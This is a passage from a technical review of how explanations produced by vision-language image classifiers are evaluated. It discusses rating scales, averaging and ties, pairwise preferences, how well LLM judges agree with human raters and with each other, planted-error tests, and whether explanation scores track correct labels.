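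A continuous share can distinguish an explanation with seven correct details out of ten from one with nine. *Believing without Seeing* measures visual fidelity as the share of an explanation's visual details that a verifier confirms. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026), also on visual question answering, identifies the visual concepts relevant to a question and calculates what fraction of them the explanation mentions, explicitly or implicitly. These two shares approximate precision and recall, respectively.

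Visual fidelity can take only a few values when an explanation is short, so it is continuous only in a loose sense. An explanation that produces two verification questions can only score 0, 0.5 or 1, which is coarser than a five-level scale. The average also depends on whether it is taken over explanations or over claims. If one explanation has one true claim out of two and another has ten out of ten, averaging their shares gives 75%, but pooling their claims gives 11 out of 12, or 92%.

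A share is also hard to interpret, since 0.90 doesn't identify the claim that failed. Hossain and colleagues interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners, one of whom said, "The most important issue is making sense of the score." Another wanted to see the distribution of scores first and then examples from it.

The team built an interface that shows both, along with the evidence behind each score. In a test, 16 researchers and practitioners found more potentially faulty explanations and scores with the interface than with a spreadsheet-style display, although some preferred the simpler display for looking closely at single cases.

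### Graded answers and what an average assumes

Annotators for *e-ViL* judged whether each explanation justified the answer, deciding for themselves how much any errors mattered. They chose yes, weak yes, weak no or no, with no neutral option, and the researchers converted these ratings to 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Annotators identified what was wrong with an explanation in a separate question, so the scale didn't have to capture both the kind of fault and its effect.

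The spacing between the scores for the four answers is a choice, although their order is hard to dispute. The annotators also rated human-written explanations, and the results for two of the datasets show how much the spacing can matter. VCR has questions about film scenes, and the task in e-SNLI-VE is to decide whether an image supports a sentence.

| Dataset | No | Weak no | Weak yes | Yes | Average score |
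|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCR | 6.9% | 5.2% | 36.6% | 51.3% | 77.3 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 10.3% | 6.9% | 27.7% | 55.1% | 76.2 |

The same annotators' answers rank the two datasets differently depending on how the answers are weighted. With equal spacing, the VCR explanations score slightly higher. VCR would also lead, by 87.9% to 82.8%, if a weak yes counted as much as a yes, but e-SNLI-VE would lead by 55.1% to 51.3% if only a plain yes counted.

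In an appendix, *e-ViL* also scores explanations by the median of the three annotators' answers. This needs numerical values only when the median falls between two answers, and the researchers then round down, so a yes and a no become a weak no. The paper's best model still came first on every dataset, so that result doesn't depend on the spacing between the answers' numerical values.

Averaging levels from 1 to 5 also assumes equal steps, so that going from "severe" to "major" hallucinations counts as much as going from one hallucination to none. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) argues that nobody can verify whether annotators perceive the steps as equal, and that averaging can reverse the true preference between two systems. It cites a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps as equal and only one justified doing so. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026)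 argues that averages of such data have no meaningful interpretation and advocates ordinal regression, a family of statistical models that use the order of the levels without assuming equal steps.

*Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) nevertheless reports averages and cites several statistical papers in defence, one of which calls such methods "perfectly appropriate". The objection loses its force in one common case, when one model has at least as large a share of explanations at or above every level as another. Its average is then at least as high, however the levels are spaced. Readers need the full distribution of ratings to check this.

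Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues mostly report averages, and very different sets of scores can have the same average. Feature lists averaged 4.81 for freedom from hallucination across 1,152 explanations. If the rest were perfect, either about 219 explanations with one hallucination each or about 55 with severe hallucinations would produce that average. The reported standard error, which grows with the spread of the scores, is 0.02. The first case would give about 0.01, so some explanations must have scored 3 or lower.

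Averaging several people's ratings of one explanation can also hide disagreement and create values that aren't on the rating scale. *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examines this for text summaries that three people rated from 1 to 5. A summary rated 2, 3 and 4 has the same average as one rated 3 by all three people, even though the raters disagreed about the first. Three ratings on this five-level scale can produce 13 different averages.

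To test whether the extra levels are meaningful, Hu and colleagues had people compare pairs of summaries again. When the two averages were neighbouring whole levels, such as 1 and 2, the new judgements matched the original order 88% of the time. When one average was a new in-between level, such as 1 and 4/3, they matched only 42% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because the second gap is a third as wide, which makes it harder to reproduce even if it is real. Still, we can learn very little from a difference of a third of a point between two summaries. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues average two people's ratings when they check their judge, which creates half points.

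### Asking people to choose between explanations

Raters can choose the better of two explanations instead of scoring each on a scale. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this for image classification. It studies concept bottleneck models, which first score an image for a set of named concepts and then predict the class from those scores. The explanations are therefore ranked lists of up to five weighted concepts rather than prose.

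The researchers compared three such models on datasets of bird species, everyday objects and scenes. They used 100 images from each dataset, each from a different class, chosen so that every model's accuracy on the sample was close to its accuracy on the full test set. Comparing the models in pairs gave three comparisons per image, or 900 in total. Three people, mostly students, judged each comparison, giving 2,700 judgements. They could prefer either explanation or call the two equally good or equally bad, and the researchers counted both of the last two answers as ties.

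| Agreement among the three people | Comparisons | Preference for one model | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 283 (31.4%) | 239 | 44 |
| Two of three | 508 (56.4%) | 380 | 128 |
| No consensus | 109 (12.1%) | – | – |

If people had picked at random among the three outcomes, 11% of comparisons would have been unanimous and 22% would have had no consensus. The annotators agreed more than that, but they still often disagreed about which explanation was more useful. They also saw the true class and each model's prediction, so some preferences may partly reflect a wrong prediction.

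Karadag and colleagues asked people to compare pairs because they expected absolute scores to be hard to keep consistent across datasets, classes and models. This is plausible, but their study doesn't test it because they didn't collect absolute scores from people. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) compared ranking with scoring on text summaries. Ranking was more reliable for coherence but not for repetition, where most scores were at the top of a seven-point scale. Ranking can't help much when raters see no difference between the items. It may not help much with conciseness and hallucination in the 2026 explanations either, since most of those scores are close to 5.

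### Ties and summed scores

Karadag and colleagues used scores rather than pairwise comparisons for the automated part of the study. When they asked judge models to choose between two explanations, swapping the order of the explanations changed the preferred model in 17.2% to 33.2% of comparisons, depending on the judge. Scoring each explanation separately avoids this problem, and a new model's explanations can be scored without comparing them with those of every older model.

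Five fairly small open models acted as judges. Each gave every list one overall score based on the relevance and variety of the concepts, their weights, and how well they supported the prediction. The team tried scales of 1–5, 1–7 and 1–9, converted the scores into preferences, with equal scores counting as ties, and measured how often these preferences matched the human consensus.

They combined the judges in two ways. With majority voting, each judge's two scores become a vote for one list, the other or a tie, and the outcome is a tie unless one option gets at least three votes. With summing, the list with the higher total from the five judges wins.

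| Match with human consensus (%) | 1–5 | 1–7 | 1–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict preferences only: summed scores | 67.3 | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| Strict preferences only: majority vote | 48.5 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
| Strict preferences only: best single judge | 53.5 | 57.6 | 63.3 |
| Including human ties: summed scores | 55.1 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Including human ties: majority vote | 54.1 | 54.7 | 51.4 |
| Including human ties: best single judge | 51.9 | 55.6 | 57.5 |

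People had a strict preference when they favoured one of the two lists. On these comparisons, ranking the three models at random without ties would match people's preferences 50% of the time, so majority voting looks no better than chance.

That comparison is unfair to voting, because every tie counts as a miss and a random strict ranking never produces one. If a judge ties a share t of the pairs and is right about a share a of the rest, then

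$$\text{recovery} = (1 - t) \times a$$

A judge that ties 30% of pairs and gets 70% of the others right is correct on only 49% of all pairs (0.7 × 0.7). Breaking the ties at random would raise this to about 64% without improving its judgement of the explanations. Karadag and colleagues don't report how often their judges tied, so readers can't tell from the table whether a low score comes from poor judgement or frequent ties.

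Coarse scales make ties hard to avoid. *Beyond correlation* (2024) points out that if a rater scores 100 items from 1 to 5, at least 20 must share a score. The chance that two explanations tie is one in five if scores are spread evenly over five levels, and one in nine with nine levels. The chance rises to one in two if half the scores are 4 and half are 5, which is closer to how judges score when most explanations are good.

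Summing breaks most of these ties because five scores from 1 to 5 can produce 21 different totals, and five scores from 1 to 9 can produce 41. Suppose the judges give one list 4, 3, 4, 4 and 3, and another list 4, 3, 3, 4 and 3. Four of the five judges score the lists equally, so a majority vote gives a tie. Summing ranks the first list higher, 18 to 17.

Summing the judges' scores can recover a small but real difference that four of the five judges missed. It can also let one judge overrule the others. If three judges prefer the first list by one point each, one sees no difference, and the fifth prefers the second list by four points, the second list wins even though more judges preferred the first. Like averaging, summing treats a point as worth the same everywhere on the scale and for every judge.

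When human ties are included, summing loses most of its advantage. It beats voting by 1.0 point on the 1–5 scale and 0.2 on the 1–7 scale, and on the 1–9 scale the best single judge slightly beats the sum. The percentages are consistent with 201 images that had a human consensus on all three pairs, 99 of which had only strict preferences. On the other 102, where people called at least one pair a tie, summing on the 1–5 scale would have matched the human consensus about 43% of the time and voting about 59%. So summing does much better than voting when people have a preference and worse when they see no difference.

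The evidence for nine levels is also weak. The 99 images give 297 comparisons, and the gap between 67.3% and 70.7% is ten of them. Karadag and colleagues chose the 1–9 scale because it did best on these same comparisons, so 70.7% is probably slightly too high. One judge, InternVL3.5-8B, did better with seven levels than with nine. The summed scores matched people's preferences 83.3% of the time when those preferences were unanimous, but few images can have had unanimous preferences for all three pairs.

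*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reached a different answer for text tasks. Twelve people and six language models rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The average human and model scores agreed most closely on 0–5 and least on 0–10, although the best scale varied between tasks.

The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues measured whether people and models gave the same scores rather than the same ranking, and their raters could use fractions, so the shorter scale didn't force ties. A finer scale may help rank explanations without making a score of 7 mean the same thing to a person and a model judge. The choice of scale can also change a model's judgments. On the more subjective tasks, the same model's scores were inconsistent across the three scales, even after rescaling.

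The final benchmark brings averages back. Karadag and colleagues convert each list's total to a value from 0 to 1 and average it over the 100 images in a dataset:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of the five judges' scores} - 5}{40}$$

On the bird images, the CBM-Suite model scores 0.4905 and LF-CBM scores 0.4855, a gap equivalent to 0.2 points in the total from five judges. The human study tested whether the totals correctly rank explanations of the same image, so it doesn't show whether such a small difference between averages is meaningful.

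### What a preference leaves out

A rater's choice between two explanations doesn't show how many errors each one contains. In the flower example, a rater who prefers the explanation that gets the pot wrong has picked the better one, but we can't tell from this choice that each explanation makes one false claim. The choice would be the same if both had also left out the orange centre. Combining "equally good" and "equally bad" into one option loses more information, since a tie can then mean that both explanations are fine or that both are useless. Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that a preferred explanation may still be incomplete.

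*e-ViL* also gives a model's explanation a score of 1 if an annotator rated it at least as highly as the human-written one for the same question, and 0 otherwise. This helps a little with differences in strictness between annotators, because each one applies the same standards to both texts. But the score doesn't measure absolute quality, as the paper notes, and a model can do well simply because the human-written explanation is poor.

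Preferences are therefore a good way to check whether a judge ranks explanations as people do, but they can't replace ratings of omission, hallucination and counting. If every model made half as many false claims, people comparing their explanations in pairs might still make the same choices.

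## How well automated judges agree with people and with each other

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues compared their judge, gpt-5-thinking-mini, with people on a small sample and with a second judge model on most of the 4,608 explanations. In both comparisons, agreement was reasonably good for textual groundedness, worse for hallucination and poor for concept counting.

### The check against people

Three researchers rated 192 explanations on all nine criteria, using the same rubric as the judge. The sample contained three explanations for every combination of format, classifier and dataset. Two researchers rated each explanation, so each pair of researchers had 64 explanations in common. The team compared the judge's score with the average of the two human scores, using rank correlation (ρ) and mean error, which is the average absolute difference in points.

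| Criterion | Rank correlation (ρ) | Mean error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Textual groundedness | 0.741 | 0.672 |
| Conciseness | 0.498 | 0.198 |
| Freedom from hallucination | 0.376 | 0.474 |
| Concept counting | 0.234 | 0.867 |

For groundedness, the judge ranked the explanations much as people did, but its scores typically differed from theirs by about two thirds of a point, which is most of the gap between "few" omissions and "one". For counting, neither its ranking nor its scores matched people's.

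These correlations are fairly imprecise because they come from 192 explanations. Rough 95% intervals are 0.67 to 0.80 for groundedness, 0.25 to 0.49 for hallucination and 0.10 to 0.36 for counting, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between groundedness and the other two.

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues treat a ρ of 0.60 as the threshold for substantial agreement, and six of the nine criteria pass it. The threshold comes from Landis and Koch's 1977 scale for kappa, which measures agreement on the scores themselves, not on their order. It is only a convention here, so a ρ of 0.61 doesn't show that a judge is good enough.

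The correlation of 0.741 also pools all four explanation formats, which probably inflates it. Description Logic axioms got much lower groundedness scores than the other formats, 2.31 on average compared with about 3.65, and a rater can recognise an axiom without looking at the image. Suppose people give axioms a 1 or a 2, equally often, and give everything else a 3 or a 4. A judge that chose at random between the same two scores for each format would reach a ρ of about 0.63. The real gap between the formats is smaller than in this example, so the inflation is smaller too. Pooling hardly inflates the correlation for freedom from hallucination, because the average scores for the four formats all lie between 4.40 and 4.81. Some of the difference between 0.741 and 0.376 may therefore come from the formats and not from how well the judge reads images. Separate correlations for each format would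 help test this, but with only 48 explanations per format they would be imprecise.

### Whether there was too little variation to rank

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues argue that the low correlations "do not reflect judge unreliability". They attribute the low correlations for hallucination and conciseness to a ceiling effect, because most explanations score close to 5 and there is little variation by which to rank them.

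The effect is real, and a simplified case shows its size. Suppose people give every explanation either a 4 or a 5, and the judge gives the same score as they do 90% of the time, whichever score it is. The correlation then depends on how many 4s there are:

| Explanations that people give a 4 | Rank correlation | Judge's 4s that people also gave a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.62 | 50% |
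| 5% | 0.50 | 32% |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows, but as errors become rarer, its false alarms start to outnumber the real errors it finds.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows a related problem with judges of text, where a standard reliability coefficient can reflect differences among the answers rather than the judge's accuracy. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points that each answer might contain, then calculated how consistently the points on a list ranked the answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, this coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. On the real answers, it was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts, so the judge's errors barely affected it.

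So a low coefficient doesn't establish whether a judge is good or bad. For hallucination, two things in the human check suggest that the ceiling only partly explains the low coefficient.

Conciseness has the higher correlation, 0.498 against 0.376, even though the judge's average scores for it are closer to the ceiling. This suggests that a lack of variation isn't the whole problem.

The mean error between the judge's scores and the human average has to be small when both give nearly everything a 5. For conciseness it is only 0.198, but for hallucination it is 0.474. If every disagreement were by one point, the judge would disagree with the human average on nearly half of the explanations. People and the judge seem to agree that hallucinations are uncommon but to disagree often about which explanations contain them.

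The ceiling also matters to users of the scores, whatever it implies about the judge. In the last row of the table above, people saw nothing wrong with about two thirds of the explanations that the judge marked down. A developer could still use the judge to estimate whether hallucinations are rare, but not to find them.

### Whether people could count consistently

For concept counting, Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues give a different reason. The criterion requires an exact count of what is in the image, and even the human raters had trouble applying it consistently.

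That is easy to believe, given the gaps in the rubric. If one person gives a 5 to an explanation without numbers and another gives it a 1, their average is 3, and the judge will be two points off the average whichever person it agrees with. The mean error of 0.867 fits this kind of disagreement. The same error would arise if the judge gave a 5 and both people gave a 1 on about 22% of the explanations, with perfect agreement on the rest.

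Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues don't report how well the human raters agreed with each other on any criterion. They sorted the explanations by format before dividing them up, so the three pairs of researchers rated different mixtures of formats. They argue that an agreement figure would therefore confuse differences between the raters with differences in difficulty. That is a reason not to compare the pairs, but the two researchers in each pair had 64 explanations in common, so the team could still have reported agreement for each pair, or for each format within a pair.

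Without those figures nobody can fully check the reply, but it is possible to work out what it would require. If the correlation between two people's ratings is r, then even a judge that always gave the true score would correlate with their average at no more than about

$$\rho_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

The formula is exact for linear correlation when the raters' errors are independent, and only approximate for ranks.

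| Correlation between two people | Highest possible correlation for a perfect judge |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.03 | 0.24 |

Human inconsistency alone could explain the 0.234 for counting only if two people's counting scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.03. The corresponding figure for hallucination is about 0.08. If people agreed more than that, some of the shortfall is due to the judge. Otherwise, the criterion doesn't work for people either, and their average is hardly a standard for testing a judge. Either way, the counting scores are a poor basis for comparing classifiers.

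People can agree on omissions and false statements when there are more of them to find. *PoSh* (2025), a study of detailed image descriptions, had students and experts compare descriptions by different models. The students' agreement was 0.509 for mistakes and 0.409 for omissions on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The experts' judgements had linear correlations of 0.727 for mistakes and 0.501 for omissions.

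Both groups agreed more about mistakes than about omissions, whereas the judge and people in the 2026 study agreed more about omissions. Raters therefore don't inevitably disagree about hallucination. The descriptions were long, so their mistakes probably varied more than those in short explanations. The difference between the studies fits the ceiling effect, but it would fit equally well if the judge were worse than people at spotting false claims.

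The third researcher gave higher ratings than the other two on every criterion. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues use this to explain the large mean errors for groundedness and local discriminativeness, and add that the judge's scores were close to those of the other two researchers. Their explanation may well be right, but it means that three trained people using the same rubric rated at different levels, which is to be expected when nobody has written down which concepts count as salient. The third researcher belonged to two of the three pairs, so the higher ratings went into two thirds of the human averages. Because the pairs rated different mixtures of formats, the higher ratings also raised the averages for some formats more than others.

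### What people could see and the judge could not

Unlike the judge, the human raters could open the support images and saw the true class on the rating form, with a green border if the classifier's label was right and a red one if it was wrong.

The support images let people check comparisons with the rival classes, but the border, a cue the judge did not have, may matter more. People who see a red border before reading the explanation may look harder for faults in it, even though they were told to rate the explanation and not the label.

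This mattered more in the sample than it would have in the full set, because at least 26% of the sampled explanations justified a wrong label, compared with about 8% overall. To avoid rating only explanations of correct labels, the team had included at least one misclassified image for every combination of format, model and dataset that had one, which was 50 of the 64. If people marked these explanations down and the judge didn't, the correlations underestimate the judge. The correlations could also overestimate it if both gave lower scores because the label was wrong, since that agreement has nothing to do with the explanation. Splitting the 192 explanations into right and wrong labels would show whether either happened, though hiding the border would have been better.

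### Tolerance-weighted agreement

To supplement correlation and mean error, Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues introduce a measure of their own. Tolerance-weighted agreement gives full credit when the judge and a person give the same score, most of the credit when they are one point apart, and none otherwise. If d is the distance between the two scores,

$$S(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d = 0 \\ 0.75 & \text{if } d = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } d > 1 \end{cases}$$

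and the overall figure is the average of S over all the explanations. The formula has no value for half a point, so the team presumably compared the judge with individual people and not with their average.

The measure is sensible because the difference between a 4 and a 5 often reflects how strict a rater is, and a judge that is off by three points should not get partial credit. It was 0.92 for conciseness and 0.90 for comprehensibility, and Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that the judge is a practical substitute for people even where the correlation is low.

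That conclusion doesn't follow, because a judge can do very well on this measure by giving everything the same score. Suppose people give 70% of explanations a 5, 20% a 4 and 10% a 3, and the judge always answers 5:

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.85$$

This judge needs neither the image nor the explanation. It ranks nothing, so its rank correlation is undefined. Now take a judge that orders the explanations perfectly but is one point stricter than people every time:

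| Judge | Tolerance-weighted agreement | Mean error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 5 | 0.85 | 0.4 | Undefined |
| Always one point below people | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1 |

The useless judge has higher agreement and lower mean error than the useful one. Tolerance-weighted agreement is therefore least informative for criteria where most scores are near 5, which are the criteria where it is meant to compensate for a low correlation.

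Comparing the real judge with one that always answers 5 would have taken one extra line in the results. Correcting for chance would also help. Cohen's κ, which other researchers used to compare visual fidelity with expert verdicts, gives the constant judge a 0 because it matches people on 70% of explanations, the same rate expected by chance.

Low agreement values are more informative than high ones. The value of only 0.64 for local discriminativeness means that the judge and the human raters were more than one point apart between 15% and 36% of the time. Averaged over all nine criteria, agreement was higher for rules (0.84) and feature lists (0.82) than for prose (0.75) and axioms (0.73). The low agreement on prose is unfortunate because a vision-language model would normally answer in prose when a user asks for a reason.

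### Two judge models on the same explanations

In the second experiment, Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues had another judge, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, score the explanations twice. It first saw only the query image, like the original judge, and then saw the support images as well. They compared the three sets of scores on the 3,504 explanations that had all three.

| Criterion | Two judges, query image only | Qwen with and without support images | GPT without and Qwen with support images |
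|---|---|---|---|
| Textual groundedness | 0.456 | 0.562 | 0.494 |
| Freedom from hallucination | 0.339 | 0.427 | 0.278 |
| Concept counting | 0.169 | 0.523 | 0.170 |

Only the model differs in the first column of correlations, and only the support images differ in the second. Both differ in the last column, so it can't separate their effects.

The clearest result is for counting, where Qwen's scores were fairly consistent with and without the support images (a correlation of 0.523) but had little relation to GPT's. The two models seem to apply different rules, perhaps for explanations without numbers. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues similarly write that the two judges partly measure different things, and that repeating the study with another judge would probably produce counting scores that couldn't be compared with theirs. Yet in their reply about the human check, they say that the low correlation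 for counting doesn't reflect an unreliable judge. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because readers can't rely on a score that depends this much on the choice of judge.

It also limits what combining judges can do. Adding up several judges' scores, as CBX-Bench did for concept lists, cancels out random errors, but adding up their counts would mostly blend two definitions.

Judges with similar averages can still disagree in this way. For freedom from hallucination, GPT's average was only 0.03 points below Qwen's with the support images, but the correlation between their scores was 0.278. For groundedness, GPT's scores were about a third of a point lower on average, which is as large as many of the differences between the classifiers.

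The effect of the support images is harder to interpret. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues classify groundedness and hallucination as sensitive to them, because Qwen's two sets of scores agreed less on these criteria than on comprehensibility (0.827), local discriminativeness (0.627) and specificity (0.620). That makes sense for hallucination, because the explanations compare classes, but groundedness depends on what is in the query image, which Qwen had both times. Images of the rival classes might change which features Qwen treats as salient, but the correlation for groundedness (0.562) is not far below those for specificity and local discriminativeness.

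The comparison lacks a third run in which Qwen scores the explanations again with exactly the same images. A reasoning model can give different scores on two identical runs, and without measuring that variation, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the support images. Much of it seems to come from something else, since conciseness hardly depends on images, yet Qwen's two sets of conciseness scores had a correlation of only 0.316, the lowest of the nine.

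Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute the low correlations for conciseness, instruction following and logical coherence largely to axioms, and write that the correlations "recover considerably" without them. But without axioms only conciseness improved, to 0.37, while instruction following fell from 0.339 to 0.30 and logical coherence from 0.496 to 0.48. Ordinary variation between runs, along with the ceiling effect for conciseness, seems a better explanation.

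### Axioms that the second judge failed to score

The 3,504 explanations are not a random sample, because Qwen often hit its output limit while still reasoning about the formal notation, before giving any scores.

| Format | Scored by GPT | Scored in all three runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 1,151 | 1,030 | 89% |
| Feature list | 1,152 | 999 | 87% |
| Rules | 1,150 | 978 | 85% |
| Logic axioms | 1,146 | 497 | 43% |

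The axioms that remained were probably shorter and simpler than the rest. Judges are likely to agree more easily about simple outputs, so the correlations for axioms may be too high, as Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues acknowledge. They base their main conclusions on the other three formats. About 13% of those explanations are also missing, although they describe the coverage as complete. If Qwen failed on the explanations that needed the most thought, the same bias affects these formats, but less strongly.

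The missing axioms also make it risky to compare this experiment with the human check and conclude that GPT scores more like people than like another model. GPT's groundedness scores had a correlation of 0.741 with people's and 0.456 with Qwen's. But axioms made up a quarter of the human sample and only 14% of this one, so the large gap between axioms and other formats contributed less to the correlation here. Each human score was also an average of two ratings, which removes some noise, while Qwen's was a single rating. Running Qwen on the 192 explanations that people rated would allow a fair comparison.

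Two judges could agree perfectly and both be wrong, since they may share a bias towards usual numbers and accept the same false count.

### A scorer trained on human ratings

Instead of giving a general model a rubric, one can train a model on people's ratings. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) did this for explanations of image classifiers in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, with a system called PASTA. The explanations were either heatmaps, which colour the regions of an image that mattered to the classifier, or lists of weighted concepts, so none were in prose.

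In the PASTA study, 24 people in India rated about 21,000 explanations of 1,000 images. Five people rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions, including whether it matched how they would explain the predicted class, whether it was trustworthy and whether it was easy to understand. PASTA uses an existing vision-language model to convert an explanation into a list of numbers, from which a small network predicts the most common of the five ratings. The team tested PASTA only on images and explanation methods that were not in its training data.

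For the question about how the rater would explain the class, the best version of PASTA reached a rank correlation of 0.501 with the most common human rating, compared with 0.844 for a randomly chosen annotator. For the question about ease of understanding, the figures were 0.247 and 0.722. The human figures are somewhat too high, because an annotator's own rating helps to determine which rating is the most common. Even so, PASTA clearly falls well short of a human annotator. The human check in the 2026 study has no such baseline, so readers can't tell how close its scorer comes to a person.

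PASTA's 0.501 and the GPT judge's 0.741 don't show which method is better, because the explanations, questions and targets differ. More fundamentally, PASTA shouldn't be used to score omissions or hallucinations, because it receives only the text and the predicted label when it scores a list of concepts. It receives the image only for heatmaps, with the colours laid over it. If the list includes stripes and the cat has none, PASTA can't detect the error. It can learn to predict that people will like explanations of cats that mention stripes, whether or not this cat has them.

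The value of agreement with people also depends on what they judged. People can say whether an explanation looks right to them, but they can't see inside the classifier to check whether it is faithful. When Kazmierczak and colleagues optimised a heatmap method for predicted human ratings alone, the predicted ratings rose, but the heatmaps began to highlight areas of no evident relevance and leave out others. In the fuller version of the study, human ratings of heatmaps were almost unrelated to faithfulness, with rank correlations between -0.05 and 0.08 for the question about how the rater would explain the class.

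### Tests with planted errors

The two judges in the 2026 study and the judges named in the tests below all predate the strongest models of December 2026, so the figures do not show how well the best current judge could do. The newer tests are better designed for this purpose. Researchers introduce a known error into a correct text and record whether the judge notices it. This avoids the ceiling effect, because the researchers decide how many texts contain an error, and it does not require people to agree on a score.

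Automated judges did poorly at catching wrong counts in *Answer with Evidence* (2026), a study of questions about roadside traffic scenes. The study planted errors in 200 answers that had passed review and gave them to two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The two models caught 50.0% and 47.4% of the wrong counts, and 26.7% and 51.1% of the cases where the boxes marking the evidence came from a different scene. The choice of model therefore made a large difference for mismatched boxes but almost none for counts. These detection rates are hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms, because a judge that flagged half of all answers at random would also catch half of the wrong counts.

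Park and colleagues, whose judges often failed to mark down a false visual detail, also tested responses planted with both a false detail and faulty reasoning. Judges without special training preferred the correct response over these more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell by more than 10% when the detail was false and the reasoning was intact. Apparently they had been recognizing the bad responses by their faulty reasoning. Poor writing could similarly raise a judge's correlation with people on real explanations, because a badly written explanation may also contain false claims, and the judge could score it correctly without checking any of them. The judge could not rely on this when a fluent explanation's only error is a wrong petal count.

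Omissions are difficult for a different reason, since there is no false statement to find. *VIABLE* (2026) plants twelve types of failure in AI assistance for visually impaired people and tests whether judges can identify them. Judges available through commercial interfaces were more accurate overall, but missing evidence remained one of the hardest failures to identify on all three datasets. The benchmark groups wrong quantities with other mistakes about objects, so it gives no separate result for counting. The categories of planted error in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) are more useful here because they include invented details, missing important details and wrong numbers, which correspond closely to this report's three criteria.

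Nobody seems to have published such a test for explanations of class labels, but it would take little work to run one on the 192 explanations that people have already rated. Someone could take the explanations that both raters gave a 5 for freedom from hallucination, change one colour in each, and see whether the judge lowers its score to 4. Deleting a feature would test groundedness in the same way, if the raters had first agreed that the feature was salient.

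Zhu's study suggests reporting a judge's errors by type and by point, as well as the correlation between its scores and the true ones. His judge's total scores had a linear correlation of 0.921 with the true scores, but almost all its errors were in one direction. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, even though it had a written list of what to look for and no image to interpret. Of the 130 points on the lists, 5 accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Someone could rewrite those five points, but the correlation alone would not identify them.

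## What the scores show about correct predictions and the model's reasons

Suppose a classifier has to label a photograph of a grebe on a lake as either a western grebe or a Laysan albatross. It outputs "western grebe" with the explanation "The bird has a red eye." The label is right, the eye is red, and albatrosses don't have red eyes. But suppose the classifier relies on the background, because the grebes in its training photographs were nearly always on water and the albatrosses on grass. It would then give the same label if the eye were brown, but would mislabel a grebe standing on a lawn.

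| Question | Answer for the grebe | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation true of the image? | Yes | Compare the text with the image |
| Is the label correct? | Yes | Compare the label with the true class |
| Did the stated features lead to the label? | No | Change the image and see what happens to the label |

The explanation would get a 5 for both freedom from hallucination and local discriminativeness. Both scores would be correct, because they depend only on the image, the text and the candidate labels.

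### Scores and correct labels

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each of their nine scores and whether the label was right. The correlation was weak for textual groundedness, at about 0.13 to 0.18 across the four formats. It was higher for local discriminativeness, at 0.30 to 0.35 in prose, feature lists and rules, and 0.21 in axioms. For freedom from hallucination and for concept counting, the correlation was not significant in at least one format.

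These correlations look small partly because few labels were wrong, about 7% outside the axiom format. At that rate, even a score without ties that ranked every explanation of a correct label above every explanation of a wrong one would have a correlation of only about 0.44. By the same arithmetic, local discriminativeness would rank a randomly chosen explanation of a correct label above a randomly chosen explanation of a wrong one roughly 85% of the time, and groundedness would do so roughly two thirds of the time.

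Discriminativeness tends to be higher when the label is correct, partly because the score measures how well the named features separate the predicted class from its rivals. If the predicted class is wrong, the features in the image will usually point to a different class, so the explanation can hardly score well without naming features that aren't there. Groundedness has no such built-in link, since a thorough description of a grebe is just as thorough under the label "albatross".

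Differences between trials and between models could also produce the correlation. Going from one support image per class to five raised accuracy by 7.0 percentage points and discriminativeness by 0.26, and adding candidate classes lowered both. The four models also rank in the same order on both measures. Across the four explanation formats, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 96.5% accuracy and an average discriminativeness of 4.18, while LLaMA 4 Scout had 88.6% and 3.05. Pooling easy trials with hard ones, and strong models with weak ones, would give a positive correlation even if scores were no higher for right labels than for wrong ones within a single model and setting. Calculating correlations for each model and setting would help to check this, but they would be imprecise because there are only about 80 wrong labels per format.

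The labels themselves may also have affected the judge's scores. In prose, logical coherence had the strongest correlation, at 0.36, although a rater can assess most of that criterion without studying the image. A judge that recognises a grebe may rate any argument for "albatross" as incoherent, despite its instructions to ignore whether the label is right. The score would then partly measure whether the judge agrees with the label, which could be useful but isn't a property of the explanation.

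Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues go further and treat discriminativeness as a good sign that the model has found the evidence that distinguishes the class. The grebe example shows why this doesn't follow from a correlation, since the classifier named the right evidence and gave the right label but based the label on the lake.

### The accuracy cost of explaining

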